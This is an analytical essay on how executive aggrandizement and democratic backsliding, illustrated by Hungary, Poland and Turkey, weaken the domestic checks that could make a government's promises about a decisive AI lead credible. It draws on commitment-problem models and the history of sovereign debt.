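# Executive aggrandizement and democratic backsliding as threats to binding commitments on AI

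## What is executive aggrandizement, and why does it matter for promises about AI?

Executive aggrandizement is the process by which an elected president or prime minister weakens, step by step and usually through legal means, the institutions that check their power. A check is any institution that can block, expose or punish an executive's act: a legislature, a court, a regulatory agency, the civil service, a state government, or the electorate. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo named the process in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), an essay on how the ways of undoing a democracy have changed since the Cold War.

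A government that expects its country to pull far ahead in AI has good reason to promise everyone else beforehand that it will share the gains, or that it will not use its lead to threaten their survival. Some theories hold that a democracy can make such promises believable because legislators, judges, officials and voters restrain whoever is in charge. If an elected leader can wear down those restraints through executive aggrandizement, the promises become less believable.

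### What sets it apart from coups, fraud and strong government

Executive aggrandizement is one form of democratic backsliding, which is a decline in the quality of a democracy's institutions, whether or not the democracy ends. Bermeo distinguishes it from several other forms. In a coup, soldiers or other members of the state elite illegally remove a leader. In an executive coup, or self-coup, the elected leader suspends the constitution all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Election-day fraud involves stuffing ballot boxes and falsifying counts. These other forms had all become rarer by the time she wrote. Between 2000 and 2013, only one democracy, Niger, had an executive coup.

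Aggrandizement had become more common. The leader stays in office and makes changes one at a time, each backed by a vote or the decree of a freely elected official, so the leader can present every step as the will of the people. Turkey is one of Bermeo's main cases. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government won a referendum on some two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 a new law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Leaders who do this often also tilt elections by changing the rules or harassing opponents long before polling day.

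Aggrandizement is hard to distinguish from the lawful growth of executive power. Legislatures often give presidents new powers, in wars and epidemics and for routine administrative reasons. Bermeo grants that established democracies routinely change their election and media laws without harm, and that outsiders often cannot prove a bad motive. A more workable test is whether other institutions can still correct the executive afterwards. If a legislature lets a president set tariffs for two years and can take the power back, it has enlarged the presidency but kept a check on it. If the president can also dismiss the judges who would hear complaints about the tariffs, much of that check is gone. Even this test is rough, because many changes may each pass it and together leave other institutions with very little power to correct the executive.

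Weakening an institution does not always harm democracy. Some of the Turkish elites who lost power under Erdoğan's laws had poor democratic credentials themselves, and in Ecuador Rafael Correa rewrote the constitution with the support of 64 percent of voters. Bermeo also thinks this kind of decline is easier to reverse than the older kinds, because opponents can win back power as long as some electoral competition survives.

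### The promise and the lead

Suppose a government makes its promise while its country is only somewhat ahead. Some years later, its companies or laboratories have AI systems that nobody else can match, and it holds a decisive AI lead, an advantage large enough to impose its preferred outcome on other states. It can now keep the promise or break it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the part of this problem that concerns survival. They worry that a rival who expects the United States to break its word might start a war to prevent the lead. They use a stricter concept than a decisive AI lead, the "decisive strategic advantage", whose holder gets its way across all levers of power and can keep that position indefinitely.

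Experts disagree about whether any such lead is possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that equals people at most tasks), assumes that the first state to reach AGI completely dominates the second. In a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the more a state must stand to gain before it strikes first. The paper's AI race lacks this restraint because the loser cannot threaten a second strike and gains no safety by waiting.

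The political scientist James Fearon rejects that premise. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, or a perfect defence against them. He reasons that nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, made a similar case on the 80,000 Hours podcast: as long as nuclear deterrence holds, it limits what even a state with far better technology can impose. By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) raises the possibility that by the mid-2030s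 AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, which would bring a disarming nuclear strike within reach of the leading state.

Fearon's objections look strong against a sudden knockout blow but weaker against a long build-up of the kind the Foundation's article describes, and nobody has evidence from an actual lead to settle the matter. The dispute also affects the two promises differently. A nuclear arsenal may protect its owner's survival whatever happens to American courts or Congress, but it cannot make another country share its wealth or medicines, and most states have no such arsenal. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, points out that a government may attack because it believes a rival is about to gain a disarming advantage, even if that belief is false.

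### Why the promise is hard to believe

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe its maker will keep, because breaking it would be impossible or would hurt the maker. A commitment problem arises when a bargain fails because one side will later gain the power and the motive to break it. For example, a baker and a young cook would both gain if she taught him her trade and he kept a promise never to open a shop on her street. But she knows the training would let him do without her, so she may refuse to teach him.

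States face a harsher form of this problem because no authority above them can enforce their agreements. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that because war destroys part of what two sides are fighting over, there is always some division both would prefer to fighting. They may fight anyway, because neither can be held to that division later. The paper traces several kinds of war to this mechanism, and in each the danger comes from a large, rapid shift in power, such as a decisive AI lead would create.

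The power-shift problem is that penalties which deter a state today may not deter it once AI has made it far stronger. The cook who dreaded a bad name in the town as an apprentice would hardly notice it with five shops and rich investors behind him. In Patell and Guest's simple game, a state backs its promise with a penalty, $m$, which it incurs only if it breaks its word. A rival then either starts a preventive war or waits. If the rival waits, the state gains its lead and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive government that values exploitation at $V_D$ will keep the promise only if $m$ is at least as large as $V_D$. But a decisive lead raises $V_D$, because there is more to gain, and lowers $m$, because foreign anger or the loss of a sum that once looked enormous hurts less.

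The type-shift problem is that the people or aims behind a promise may change before it falls due. The cook may sell his shops to a chain whose managers never promised anything, or he may stop caring about his old teacher. In the game, a restrained government turns aggressive with probability $p$ before the lead arrives. If the rival would lose $c$ from a preventive war and $V_B$ from exploitation by the leader, it waits only while $p$ is no greater than $c/V_B$. For example, if it would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it will wait if it thinks the chance of a turn is 20 percent or less, and attack if it thinks the chance is higher. If the rival thinks the lead has only a 50 percent chance of ever arriving, this threshold rises to 40 percent.

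That threshold depends on a condition that Patell and Guest do not mention. If the penalty is large enough to make even an aggressive government keep its promise, a change of leadership makes no difference. Intentions matter when the penalty is too small to do that, which they think is the most likely case.

Domestic checks affect both $m$ and $p$. A legislature or court that can punish a leader adds to $m$, and one that can block the act removes the option. Checks also lower $p$, because many people have to change their minds before the state does. Once one leader controls those people, the state's aims change whenever that leader's do. Executive aggrandizement therefore weakens the promise by lowering $m$ and raising $p$, but only to the extent that the checks would have protected foreigners. Patell and Guest propose a stronger role for Congress in decisions on war, among other measures,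 but they doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited.

### When the checks are weak

The damage depends on when the checks weaken. If they are already weak when a government makes its promise, other states can see this and discount the promise from the start. No state is betrayed, because none relied on the promise. But the bargain fails, and rivals race harder or consider preventive action, although a believable promise would have left both sides better off.

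Erosion of checks is more dangerous when it happens after the promise but before the state gains its lead, because other states may already have acted on their trust. An ally may have rented access to the leader's systems and let its own laboratories decline. A rival may have slowed its programme. If they notice the checks failing, they can still respond, but they have less and less time to do so, and on Powell's argument this is when war is most likely. They may also not notice. Bermeo observes that changes to electoral commissions or voter registration often seem too arcane to bring people into the streets, and such changes are no easier for a foreign ministry to judge from abroad. But the interval may also be long enough for voters to elect a government that restores what an earlier one dismantled.

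Once the lead has arrived, other states' beliefs matter much less because they can no longer do much about it. They depend on how the leader behaves, and foreign punishment is at its weakest, so domestic checks may be nearly all that remains. Those checks also have to work quickly, because a court that rules after eighteen months, or an electorate that votes in three years, may punish a broken promise without having prevented the harm. A decade of healthy institutions doesn't help if they fail at this point, though earlier damage may do little lasting harm if they have recovered by then. Patell and Guest note that adversaries may expect to catch up, in which case restraint has to last only until they do.

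### Erosion without machines

A leader can expand executive power without advanced AI in government by filling courts and agencies with loyal appointees, winning rulings that widen presidential powers, declaring emergencies, and relying on legislators of the same party not to intervene. People still do the work of the state, so the leader needs enough of them to cooperate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a different route, in which leaders use a perfectly obedient bureaucracy run by AI to avoid human checks. Replacing officials, soldiers or workers with machines would remove their power to refuse, and leaders might well combine this with the older methods. The older methods are already in use. Researchers at the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish body that scores the world's democracies, call the American case since 2025 the fastest executive aggrandizement in modern history, according to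 *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), a sharply critical post on the constitutional-law site Verfassungsblog.

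## Do domestic checks make governments keep their promises?

The belief that a government can bind itself by dividing its own power comes largely from the history of royal borrowing. A king seeking a loan faced much the same commitment problem as a state that expects a decisive AI lead, because nobody could make him repay the money once he had it.

### The king's creditors

In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the loan came due, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He demanded renewal every year after that, and for several years paid no interest. The lenders waited until 1628 for their money, and by the 1630s neither London nor foreign bankers would lend to the Crown.

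In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that a ruler can make his promises credible by building a record of keeping them or by accepting rules that leave him no room to break them. They think a good record alone is seldom enough. A king fighting for survival cares little about loans he might want in ten years, so wars repeatedly led to default. A ruler also has less reason to protect his reputation once he has another source of money. Edward I seized the wealth of England's Jews when Italian merchants began lending on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France seized the Templars' wealth in similar circumstances. Like Edward, a state with a decisive AI lead would no longer need the partners whose trust it had sought.

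England got its binding rules after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which replaced James II with William and Mary. The Crown now needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan. It could no longer make law alone or dismiss judges who ruled against it, and the fate of James II had shown that Parliament could remove a king. In return, Parliament voted enough tax to keep the government solvent, which removed the usual reason to default. People with money to lend were well represented in Parliament, so they could block a default.

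Government debt then rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or about 40 percent of the country's output. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s. Lenders presumably lent much more at much lower rates because they expected the government to repay them.

Historians have disputed nearly every part of this account. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, reviews the criticisms, including that English interest rates did not match the best on the continent until 1730. He still sees a sharp break but explains it differently. In his view, Parliament gained a veto over new debt but never had one over default. If the taxes set aside for a loan fell short, either the Crown or Parliament could cause a partial default by refusing to agree to new taxes.

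Cox puts more weight on a routine that Parliament developed. Parliament specified what each grant was for, audited how the Crown had spent it, and granted taxes only for short periods so that it could punish misuse. He calculates that the revenue Parliament could threaten to cut off was about 7 percent of James II's annual income and 69 percent of William III's. Long-term government debt was zero until 1693 and reached £29.6 million by 1715.

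The English Crown gave up control over borrowing in 1693, when it needed money for a war with France and some of its taxes were about to expire. If governments accept limits mainly when they need something, a believable promise about AI is easier to get before the leading state secures its lead, while it still wants investment, chips or allies.

Schultz and Weingast's *The Democratic Advantage* (2003) extended the argument to rivalry between states. It argued that liberal governments can borrow more at lower interest rates because lenders can punish leaders who default, and that this gives those governments an advantage in long contests. Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) made a related argument about international agreements. Legislators usually have to pass the laws and approve the funding that put an agreement into effect, so a leader who involves them early gives foreign partners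 better reason to rely on it.

Both rest on the political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players, the people or bodies whose consent a government needs before it can change a policy. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the harder it is to make any change, including one that would break a promise. But *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type* (Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh, 2012) points out that even many veto players may not prevent a default, because all of them may prefer it. The paper cites research in which interest rates moved with the preferences of the legislative majority or of key coalition partners. A promise is safer when at least one veto player would lose if it were broken.

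### What each check could do about a broken AI promise

Suppose a government has promised its allies a fixed share of the computing capacity that runs its best AI systems. It has also promised a rival that it will not use those systems to disable the rival's nuclear command network. Some years later, its leader decides to break both promises. Domestic checks can stop or punish this only if the people responsible for them find out, have the legal right to act, are willing to act, and do so soon enough to matter.

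A legislature has the widest choice of sanctions, since it can hold hearings, refuse money, change the law or remove the leader. It would soon hear about the allies' lost capacity, because the allies would complain, whereas only a few members with security clearance might learn of a secret operation against the rival. It may be unwilling to act when the leader's own party holds the majority. It also needs a punishment that it can carry out without doing too much harm. Cox notes that English members of Parliament hesitated to cut off money with troops in the field, because doing so might lose the war. They settled on forcing out the ministers who had advised the king, which was a more believable threat because it did the country little harm. A legislature would have the same difficulty if its only way to punish a broken AI promise were to stop funding the whole AI programme.

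Courts can order officials to honour a promise, but only after somebody brings a case. That person needs standing, which is the legal right to sue over a particular injury, and the judge needs a law or contract to apply. An allied company that had signed a contract for computing capacity might have both, while a rival government that relied on a speech would have neither. Courts are also slow, and they depend on others to carry out their orders.

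Officials in agencies and the civil service are usually the first to know of a breach, because the leader needs them to carry it out. They can ask for written orders, object, delay, warn legislators or refuse. A regulator with its own legal powers could do more, such as withhold a licence. But officials need protection from dismissal, or at least some confidence that others will stand by them. Losing them also weakens the other checks, since legislators and judges learn much of what they know about the executive from people inside it. Carothers (2026) argues in *The Effects of U.S. Democratic Backsliding on U.S. Power* that loyalty tests and the punishment of career officials in the United States have made those who remain less willing to speak frankly.

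Voters can remove the leader, and no legal technicality stops them. But they can do so only at scheduled elections, they know only what others have revealed, and they may approve of the breach. Patell and Guest doubted that voters would object to breaking promises to adversaries. That doubt applies less to promises to allies, whose anger might deprive voters of jobs, bases or cheap imports.

A promise to allies therefore gets more protection at home than a promise to a rival. Companies that sell capacity abroad would lose money if the government cut off the allies, and generals who rely on allied bases would object too. Hardly anyone at home loses directly when the government breaks its word to a rival, unless the rival retaliates. This is a serious gap in the analogy with debt. Kalyanpur, who reviews the debt literature on his blog *The Price of Power*, notes that Schultz and Weingast's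 theory assumes the creditors are people inside the country with a voice in its politics. The beneficiaries of an AI promise would mostly live abroad.

### How strong a check has to be

These considerations fit into a simple condition. Let $p$ be the chance that a check acts if the leader breaks the promise, $c$ the cost it then imposes on the leader, and $g$ the leader's gain from breaking it. A leader who weighs the two sides keeps the promise if

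$$p \times c \geq g.$$

The letters here are not those of Patell and Guest's game, but $p \times c$ plays the same role as their penalty $m$, or at least the domestic part of it.

Suppose a leader would gain 10 by breaking a promise but lose 40 if a domestic check acted in response. Let $p$ be the chance that the check acts. The leader keeps the promise as long as the expected loss, $40p$, is greater than 10, which requires $p$ to be above 0.25. If the check erodes and $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the leader still keeps the promise. If $p$ then falls to 0.2, the expected loss is only 8 and the leader breaks it. Foreign partners have to guess the value of $p$, and they may not notice the small drop that takes it below 0.25.

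Erosion can also work by making the checks fail together. Suppose a legislature, a court and an independent regulator each have only a 0.2 chance of acting, and any one of them could impose the full cost of 40. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is $1 - 0.8^3$, about 0.49, and the promise holds. If the leader's party comes to control all of them, so that they act together or not at all, the chance falls to 0.2 and the promise fails. Scoring the institutions one by one would show no decline, because each still has a 0.2 chance of acting.

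A decisive AI lead might raise the gain from breaking the promise to 100. The leader would then break it whatever the state of the country's institutions, because even a check that is certain to act imposes a penalty of only 40. Erosion of the checks matters only where they could have been strong enough to deter the leader. If a decisive lead is worth as much as some writers think, healthy courts and a hostile press would not have protected the rival, so it loses no protection when they decline.

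This conclusion applies to checks that punish. A check that blocks the act reduces the leader's expected gain. If $q$ is the chance that the attempt fails, the expected gain falls to $(1 - q) \times g$. With a gain of 100 and a cost of 40 whether or not the attempt succeeds, the promise holds once $q$ reaches 0.6. Officials who refuse to launch an operation, or a legislature that has to release the money first, can protect a promise when no punishment could. When the stakes are high, losing these checks would do more damage than losing institutions that act afterwards.

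The condition also implies that eroding domestic checks does more harm if an AI lead is less decisive. Someone who agrees with Fearon that nuclear weapons will limit what an AI leader can impose should set $g$ fairly low, and at low stakes ordinary checks can hold a leader to a promise. The promise to share computing capacity is also in this range, because breaking it would bring the leader some money and leverage but nothing like world dominance.

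Real leaders do not calculate this precisely. They may overestimate their chance of breaking a promise without consequences, or keep promises out of habit or conviction. The condition is most useful for showing which quantity an argument about checks depends on.

### What the debt markets show

Government debt is the best place to test the theory that domestic checks make governments keep their promises, because it consists of thousands of promises, each with a price and a due date. Historical studies mostly support the theory, but for a long time studies of recent decades did not. Beaulieu and colleagues, who include Saiegh, summarise two of these. Saiegh's earlier study of eighty developing countries from 1971 to 1997 found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to reschedule their debts and paid about the same interest. Archer, Biglaiser and DeRouen compared the credit ratings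 of fifty developing countries from 1987 to 2003 and found that trade, inflation, growth and past defaults affected the ratings, while the type of government had little effect.

Beaulieu and colleagues replied that these studies had left out most of the untrustworthy borrowers. In 1987–2003, counting each country once for each year, 67 percent of the democratic cases had a rating from Moody's or Standard & Poor's, the two main agencies, against 17 percent of the autocratic ones. The rated autocracies were mostly oil kingdoms, dictatorships that Western governments valued as partners, and stable regimes in large emerging markets such as China, so comparing them with democracies is a poor way to judge autocracies in general.

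Their own model covers rich and poor countries from 1963 to 2008. They assume that a government seeks a rating only if it expects one good enough to make borrowing worthwhile. They first estimate the chance that a country gets a rating, and then how good the rating is, correcting for which countries entered the market.

Democracies were much more likely to get a rating in every version of the model, even with controls for economic conditions. The evidence that they get better ratings is weaker. They do better when the model controls for the total size of the economy, but the advantage disappears when it controls for income per head in the usual way. The three authors answer that good institutions make countries richer over time, so holding income constant hides part of the institutions' effect. They may well be right, but the advantage in rating quality then depends on a claim about the causes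 of growth.

Access to credit and credit ratings both measure how far others trust a government to pay. Saiegh's rescheduling figures measure what governments did, and democracies had the worse record. The reply may explain this too, since democracies entered the bond market with weaker economies, but that is not evidence that they keep their word more often. With AI promises, trust alone might still help avert a preventive war, but an ally that had already given up its own laboratories would need the promise to be kept.

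More recent research tries to find out which features of democracy help governments borrow. Ballard-Rosa, Mosley and Wellhausen (2024), in *Contingent Advantage?*, examine governments' sales of new debt and find that constraints on the executive and openness about policy help, but elections themselves do not seem to. They also find that investors' attention to a country's politics varies with conditions in world capital markets. When money is plentiful, autocracies can borrow a good deal.

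*Democracy, public debt transparency, and sovereign creditworthiness*, a study of developing countries, finds that open reporting of public debt does not depend on democracy, and that controlling for such reporting removes most of the apparent effect of regime type, the rule of law and property rights on creditworthiness. Lenders may care more about whether they can see a government's accounts than about who can punish its finance minister. This fits the auditing that Cox found in England, though a government can publish its debts far more easily than it can reveal what its most advanced AI systems are doing.

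Overall, this work gives the theory moderate support when the stakes are ordinary. A government that defaults gains at most what it owes, and it usually wants to borrow again. Neither is true of a state that breaks a commitment from a position of decisive superiority, and there is no comparable record of such cases.

### Exits, and the missing evidence on backsliding

Another test is whether governments stay in the organisations they have joined. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 488 exits since 1914. They find that governments usually leave for strategic reasons, face negative consequences, and often come back. Many leave as a last attempt to win changes they could not get as members.

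Domestic checks do not seem to have prevented democracies from leaving international organisations. Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have all been among the most frequent leavers. This is evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which democracies stay because many people would have to agree to leave. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because most organisations allow members to leave after giving notice, so leaving need not break a promise. Democracies also join more organisations, so they have more to leave.

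Countries' tendency to return to agreements they have left is reassuring for most kinds of cooperation, since leaving a cultural body for six years and then rejoining does limited damage. But a government that abandoned a promise of restraint on AI for six years might do so when its lead in AI was greatest, and returning to the promise later would repair little of the damage.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns countries whose checks are weakening, partly because of how researchers classify governments. The definition that Beaulieu and colleagues use counts a country as a democracy if voters elect the executive and the legislature, more than one party competes, and a governing party has at some time lost an election and handed over power. A country whose president has packed the courts and purged the civil service can still meet all these criteria and be classified with Norway. A graded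 scale of democracy does better, but it can give the same middling score to a country that is becoming less democratic and one that is becoming more so, even though lenders and allies might treat them quite differently.

Most research on changes in domestic checks studies countries that are becoming more democratic rather than less democratic. Mansfield and Pevehouse (2006), in *Democratization and International Organizations*, argue that such countries are especially likely to join international organisations. Their leaders struggle to convince people at home that reforms will last, so they take on outside obligations that make the reforms harder to reverse. A leader who has spent years weakening domestic checks has little reason to seek new constraints, even though outside obligations could in principle reassure foreigners in the same way.

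In a conference paper, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that suspending a backsliding member from an international organisation damages its government's reputation, especially if the state is a democracy or economically weaker. Suspension alone has no effect on the country's level of democracy. So outsiders can damage the reputation of a government that erodes domestic checks without restoring those checks, and they have the least effect on a rich country, which a leader in AI would almost certainly be.

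The evidence on the United States since 2025 is mostly informed argument. Carothers, who directs the Carnegie Endowment's programme on democracy, writes that Canada, Germany and Britain have reacted to sudden changes in American strategy by relying less on Washington for security and trade, and that adversaries now have reason to wonder whether a deal will outlast the administration that signed it. He attributes much of this to polarization, which makes foreign policy swing when power changes hands. Polarization is a different mechanism from executive aggrandizement. It could cause equally large swings in a country with healthy courts and elections, since elections bring the other side to power. His essay supports the claim that allies have lost trust, but it cannot establish how much of the loss comes from weaker checks.

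A direct test would follow several dozen countries as their domestic checks eroded and compare how they treated their treaties, debts and allies before and after. It would also have to separate the effects of erosion from those of the economic crises and changes of party that often come with it. Such research is scarce, so even if checks help governments keep their promises, the claim that losing them makes governments less reliable rests more on theory than on observation.

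### Could a stronger executive keep more promises?

Defenders of executive power can accept most of this and still object that checks stop governments from making promises in the first place. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson negotiated the peace treaty that created the League of Nations, but the US Senate refused to approve it. *Vetoing Co-operation* (Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse, 2007) found a similar pattern in trade. Governments with more veto players are less likely to enter preferential trade agreements, in which countries give each other's goods easier access. Countries might have to reach an AI agreement within weeks, and a US president who needs sixty-seven senators to approve a treaty may be unable to commit the country in that time.

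Checks can also make it harder for a government to keep a promise after signing it. Some promises only require the government to refrain from something, but others require it to act repeatedly, by voting money, issuing licences or renewing a law, and each of these steps gives a veto player a chance to block it. Beaulieu and colleagues mention the downgrade of American debt in 2011, which followed months of wrangling between a Democratic president and a Republican House of Representatives. Divided government had made payment look less certain, even though nobody had decided to cheat the bondholders. A promise to share computing capacity has the same problem, because it needs continuing consent.

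The history of debt gives the objection more support. According to figures Cox quotes, the English Crown was paying 10 percent on short-term loans in the early 1690s, while France offered long-term lenders 5 percent and Habsburg Austria offered them 5 to 6 percent. Cox explains that continental monarchs controlled their own taxes, so lenders could expect them to find the money. A king who had to ask Parliament for every new tax might want to repay but be unable to. Credibility depends partly on the ability to keep a promise, and a strong executive has more of that ability.

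A strong executive can conclude more agreements than a divided government, but it is also freer to break them. Whether a partner gains on balance depends on what it loses in a breach. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten agreements are possible and each is worth 10 to the partner if the other side keeps it. A divided government concludes four and keeps 90 percent of its promises, while a strong executive concludes nine and keeps half. If a broken promise leaves the partner where it started, the strong executive is the better one to deal with, because its nine agreements are worth 45 in expectation and the divided government's four are worth 36.

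Now suppose the partner loses 20 from a breach, because it has closed its own laboratories or slowed its programme in reliance on the promise. The four agreements with the divided government are then worth 28, and the nine with the strong executive are worth minus 45, so a sensible partner would refuse all nine. The strong executive would have to keep about 77 percent of its promises to be as good a partner as the divided government. Its advantage is therefore greatest in small, quick deals that the other side can leave, and weakest when the other side has to make itself dependent on the promise.

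Barack Obama concluded the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme without asking the Senate to ratify it as a treaty, and it probably would not have survived such a vote. His successor abandoned it three years later. The episode supports both sides of the argument, because the president's freedom to act alone made the deal possible and also let the next president drop it. Ratification might have given the agreement firmer political support, though a president may still have some power to withdraw from a treaty unilaterally.

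A government can give its leader more power over some decisions than others. A legislature could let the leader conclude AI agreements quickly but require its own consent before anyone broke them. That would answer much of the complaint about speed. But a leader who wanted to change this arrangement could weaken it with the same methods of executive aggrandizement that work on courts.

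## How do elected leaders weaken checks from within?

Elected leaders are rarely strong enough to take on every check at once. They usually start where the law already lets them act freely, and each institution they win over makes the next one easier to win over.

### The usual sequence

Elected leaders tend to start with appointments because these require no new powers. Constitutions already let someone choose judges, regulators and agency heads, and these posts regularly fall vacant. A leader who fills them with loyalists can say, often truthfully, that earlier governments did the same.

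Judges serve long terms, and a leader who waits for them to retire may wait a decade. A friendly legislature can shorten the wait by adding seats to a court or lowering the retirement age. It can also bar the courts from hearing certain kinds of cases. Legislatures have long set such rules, so the leader can cite legitimate precedents. Once the leader's appointees form a majority on the highest court, the government can pass laws that the previous judges would have struck down.

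One such law may let the government dismiss officials outright or reclassify them, which means moving their posts out of a legal category that protects them from dismissal. The government will argue that officials are obstructing the programme it was elected to carry out, which is sometimes true. Dismissed officials would normally sue, but they now face judges friendlier to the government. The dismissals can also discourage the remaining officials from objecting.

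Emergency powers then become easier to use and prolong, because the people who might have questioned whether the emergency was real, or ended it, are often no longer in office. These powers let a leader make law by decree, and most constitutions allow something like this in a war, an epidemic or an uprising.

Leaders reduce what everyone else finds out by controlling prosecutors and putting pressure on the news media. Prosecutors can drop cases against the leader's friends and open cases against opponents. The government can withhold its advertising from critical newspapers or send tax inspectors to investigate them. It can describe each of these decisions as ordinary law enforcement or sensible budgeting.

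Leaders often change election rules late, because such changes threaten the opposition directly and an early attempt would face independent judges, hostile broadcasters and an impartial electoral commission. Suppose five institutions each independently have a 0.3 probability of blocking such a change. The chance that at least one blocks it is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 0.83. It falls to $1 - 0.7^2$, or 0.51, once the leader has captured three of them, and to 0.3 after a fourth.

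Opponents struggle to know when to object. *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, uses the legal scholar Ozan Varol's term "stealth" for measures that look democratic but are meant to give the incumbent an electoral advantage. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard 2021) draws on sixteen cases and finds that a series of small abuses divides and disorients the opposition.

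*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews a model in which voters face a similar difficulty. Some leaders want to reform the courts only to get their policies through, while others, whom the review calls closet autocrats, want the power for its own sake. Both may propose the same reform, so voters cannot tell them apart. Voters can insist on modest reforms, but they then give up some of the policies they want. Those who badly want the policies will instead accept a fair risk that their leader is a closet autocrat.

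### Hungary after 2010

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53 percent of the vote and 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's parliament. This two-thirds majority allowed them to amend the constitution without help from any other party.

Until July 2010, a committee with one member from each parliamentary party nominated judges to Hungary's Constitutional Court, so a government needed some opposition support. The new majority then gave the parties places on the committee in proportion to their seats, which gave Fidesz control. A law that month let the government dismiss officials without giving a reason. By the end of the year, parliament had filled a new Media Council with Fidesz's nominees and had made Péter Polt, a former member of the party, chief prosecutor. The council members and Polt had nine-year terms, long enough to outlast two elections.

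Hungary's Constitutional Court resisted for a while. In October 2010 it struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on severance pay for public employees. Within a month parliament had amended the constitution to stop the judges reviewing most laws on budgets and taxes, and had passed the tax again. In February 2011 the judges struck down a law on dismissing officials, and parliament replaced it with one that let the government dismiss them for "loss of trust". That year parliament also raised the number of judges from eleven to fifteen, and by 2013 Fidesz had chosen most of them.

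In April 2011 Hungary's parliament adopted a new constitution with votes from the governing parties alone. The constitution left many subjects to "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change. The government also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than two hundred, many of them senior. In November 2012 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that this was unlawful age discrimination. By then many of their posts had been filled, and a large number of the retired judges took compensation instead of returning.

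A new election law in December 2011 cut Hungary's parliament to 199 seats, redrew every district and abolished the second round of voting, which had helped smaller parties combine against the leading candidate. In April 2014 Fidesz's share of the vote fell to 45 percent, but it still won 133 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. In 2018 pro-government owners gave more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation, which the government exempted from competition rules.

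Orbán had little need to rule by decree before 2020 because he had a two-thirds majority in parliament. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid epidemic, parliament gave him open-ended emergency powers, which it withdrew that June. His government later declared further emergencies, including one in 2022 over the war in Ukraine.

Orbán's defenders had a reasonable legal case for most of this. Voters had given him a landslide, and the old constitution, which formally dated from 1949, allowed a two-thirds majority to change anything. No step abolished the right to vote or closed parliament. But by 2014 his party had chosen the people who heard election complaints, prosecuted government corruption and regulated broadcasters.

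### Poland and Turkey

Poland's Law and Justice party won 38 percent of the vote and a bare majority of seats in October 2015. It could not amend the constitution, so it relied on ordinary laws and sometimes ignored the Constitutional Tribunal. In December 2015 its majority elected five judges to the Tribunal, three of them to seats that the previous parliament had lawfully filled. When the Tribunal ruled against the government's changes in March 2016, the government refused to publish the ruling. That month the justice minister also took over the office of chief prosecutor. In 2017 parliament gave itself the power to choose the judges on the council that nominates other judges.

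Turkey's government gained influence over the courts through a 2010 referendum and a 2014 law on the judiciary. After some army officers attempted a coup in July 2016, President Erdoğan declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. His government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree, and the authorities removed about 4,000 judges and prosecutors. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and gave its powers to the president. Liddiard's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?* lists Turkey among the wealthiest democracies ever to revert to autocracy.

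Emergency rule was central in Turkey and marginal in Poland, so the sequence is typical but not fixed. How far each leader got also depended on what the constitution allowed a majority to do, and on luck. The attempted coup gave Erdoğan a reason for mass dismissals that Polish ministers never had.

### What Hungary's 2026 election shows

Orbán won three more elections after 2010. On 12 April 2026, his coalition lost to Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, who had once supported Fidesz. Tisza won 53.2 percent of the party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Orbán's coalition won 38.6 percent and 52 seats, down from 135. Turnout was 79 percent, the highest since the end of communist rule, and Orbán conceded the same night.

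After sixteen years of aggrandizement, voters still removed him under rules he had written, and he accepted the result, even though most of the judges, prosecutors and broadcasters were on his side.

A new government may need a large majority to restore the checks. Keystone-SDA's *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026) reports that Magyar's majority lets him amend the constitution and replace officials whom Orbán appointed, and that with fewer seats he could have had his reforms blocked by the Constitutional Court. His party, Tisza, owes the margin largely to an electoral system that favours the winner. If seats had been shared in proportion to the list vote, Tisza would have had about 109, short of the 133 it needed for two-thirds.

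In Poland, Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, but the new coalition under Donald Tusk had no such margin. It lacked the three-fifths of votes needed to override a veto by the president, an ally of the old government. Law and Justice also backed the president elected in 2025. Loyal office-holders can delay the repair of checks for years after their party loses power.

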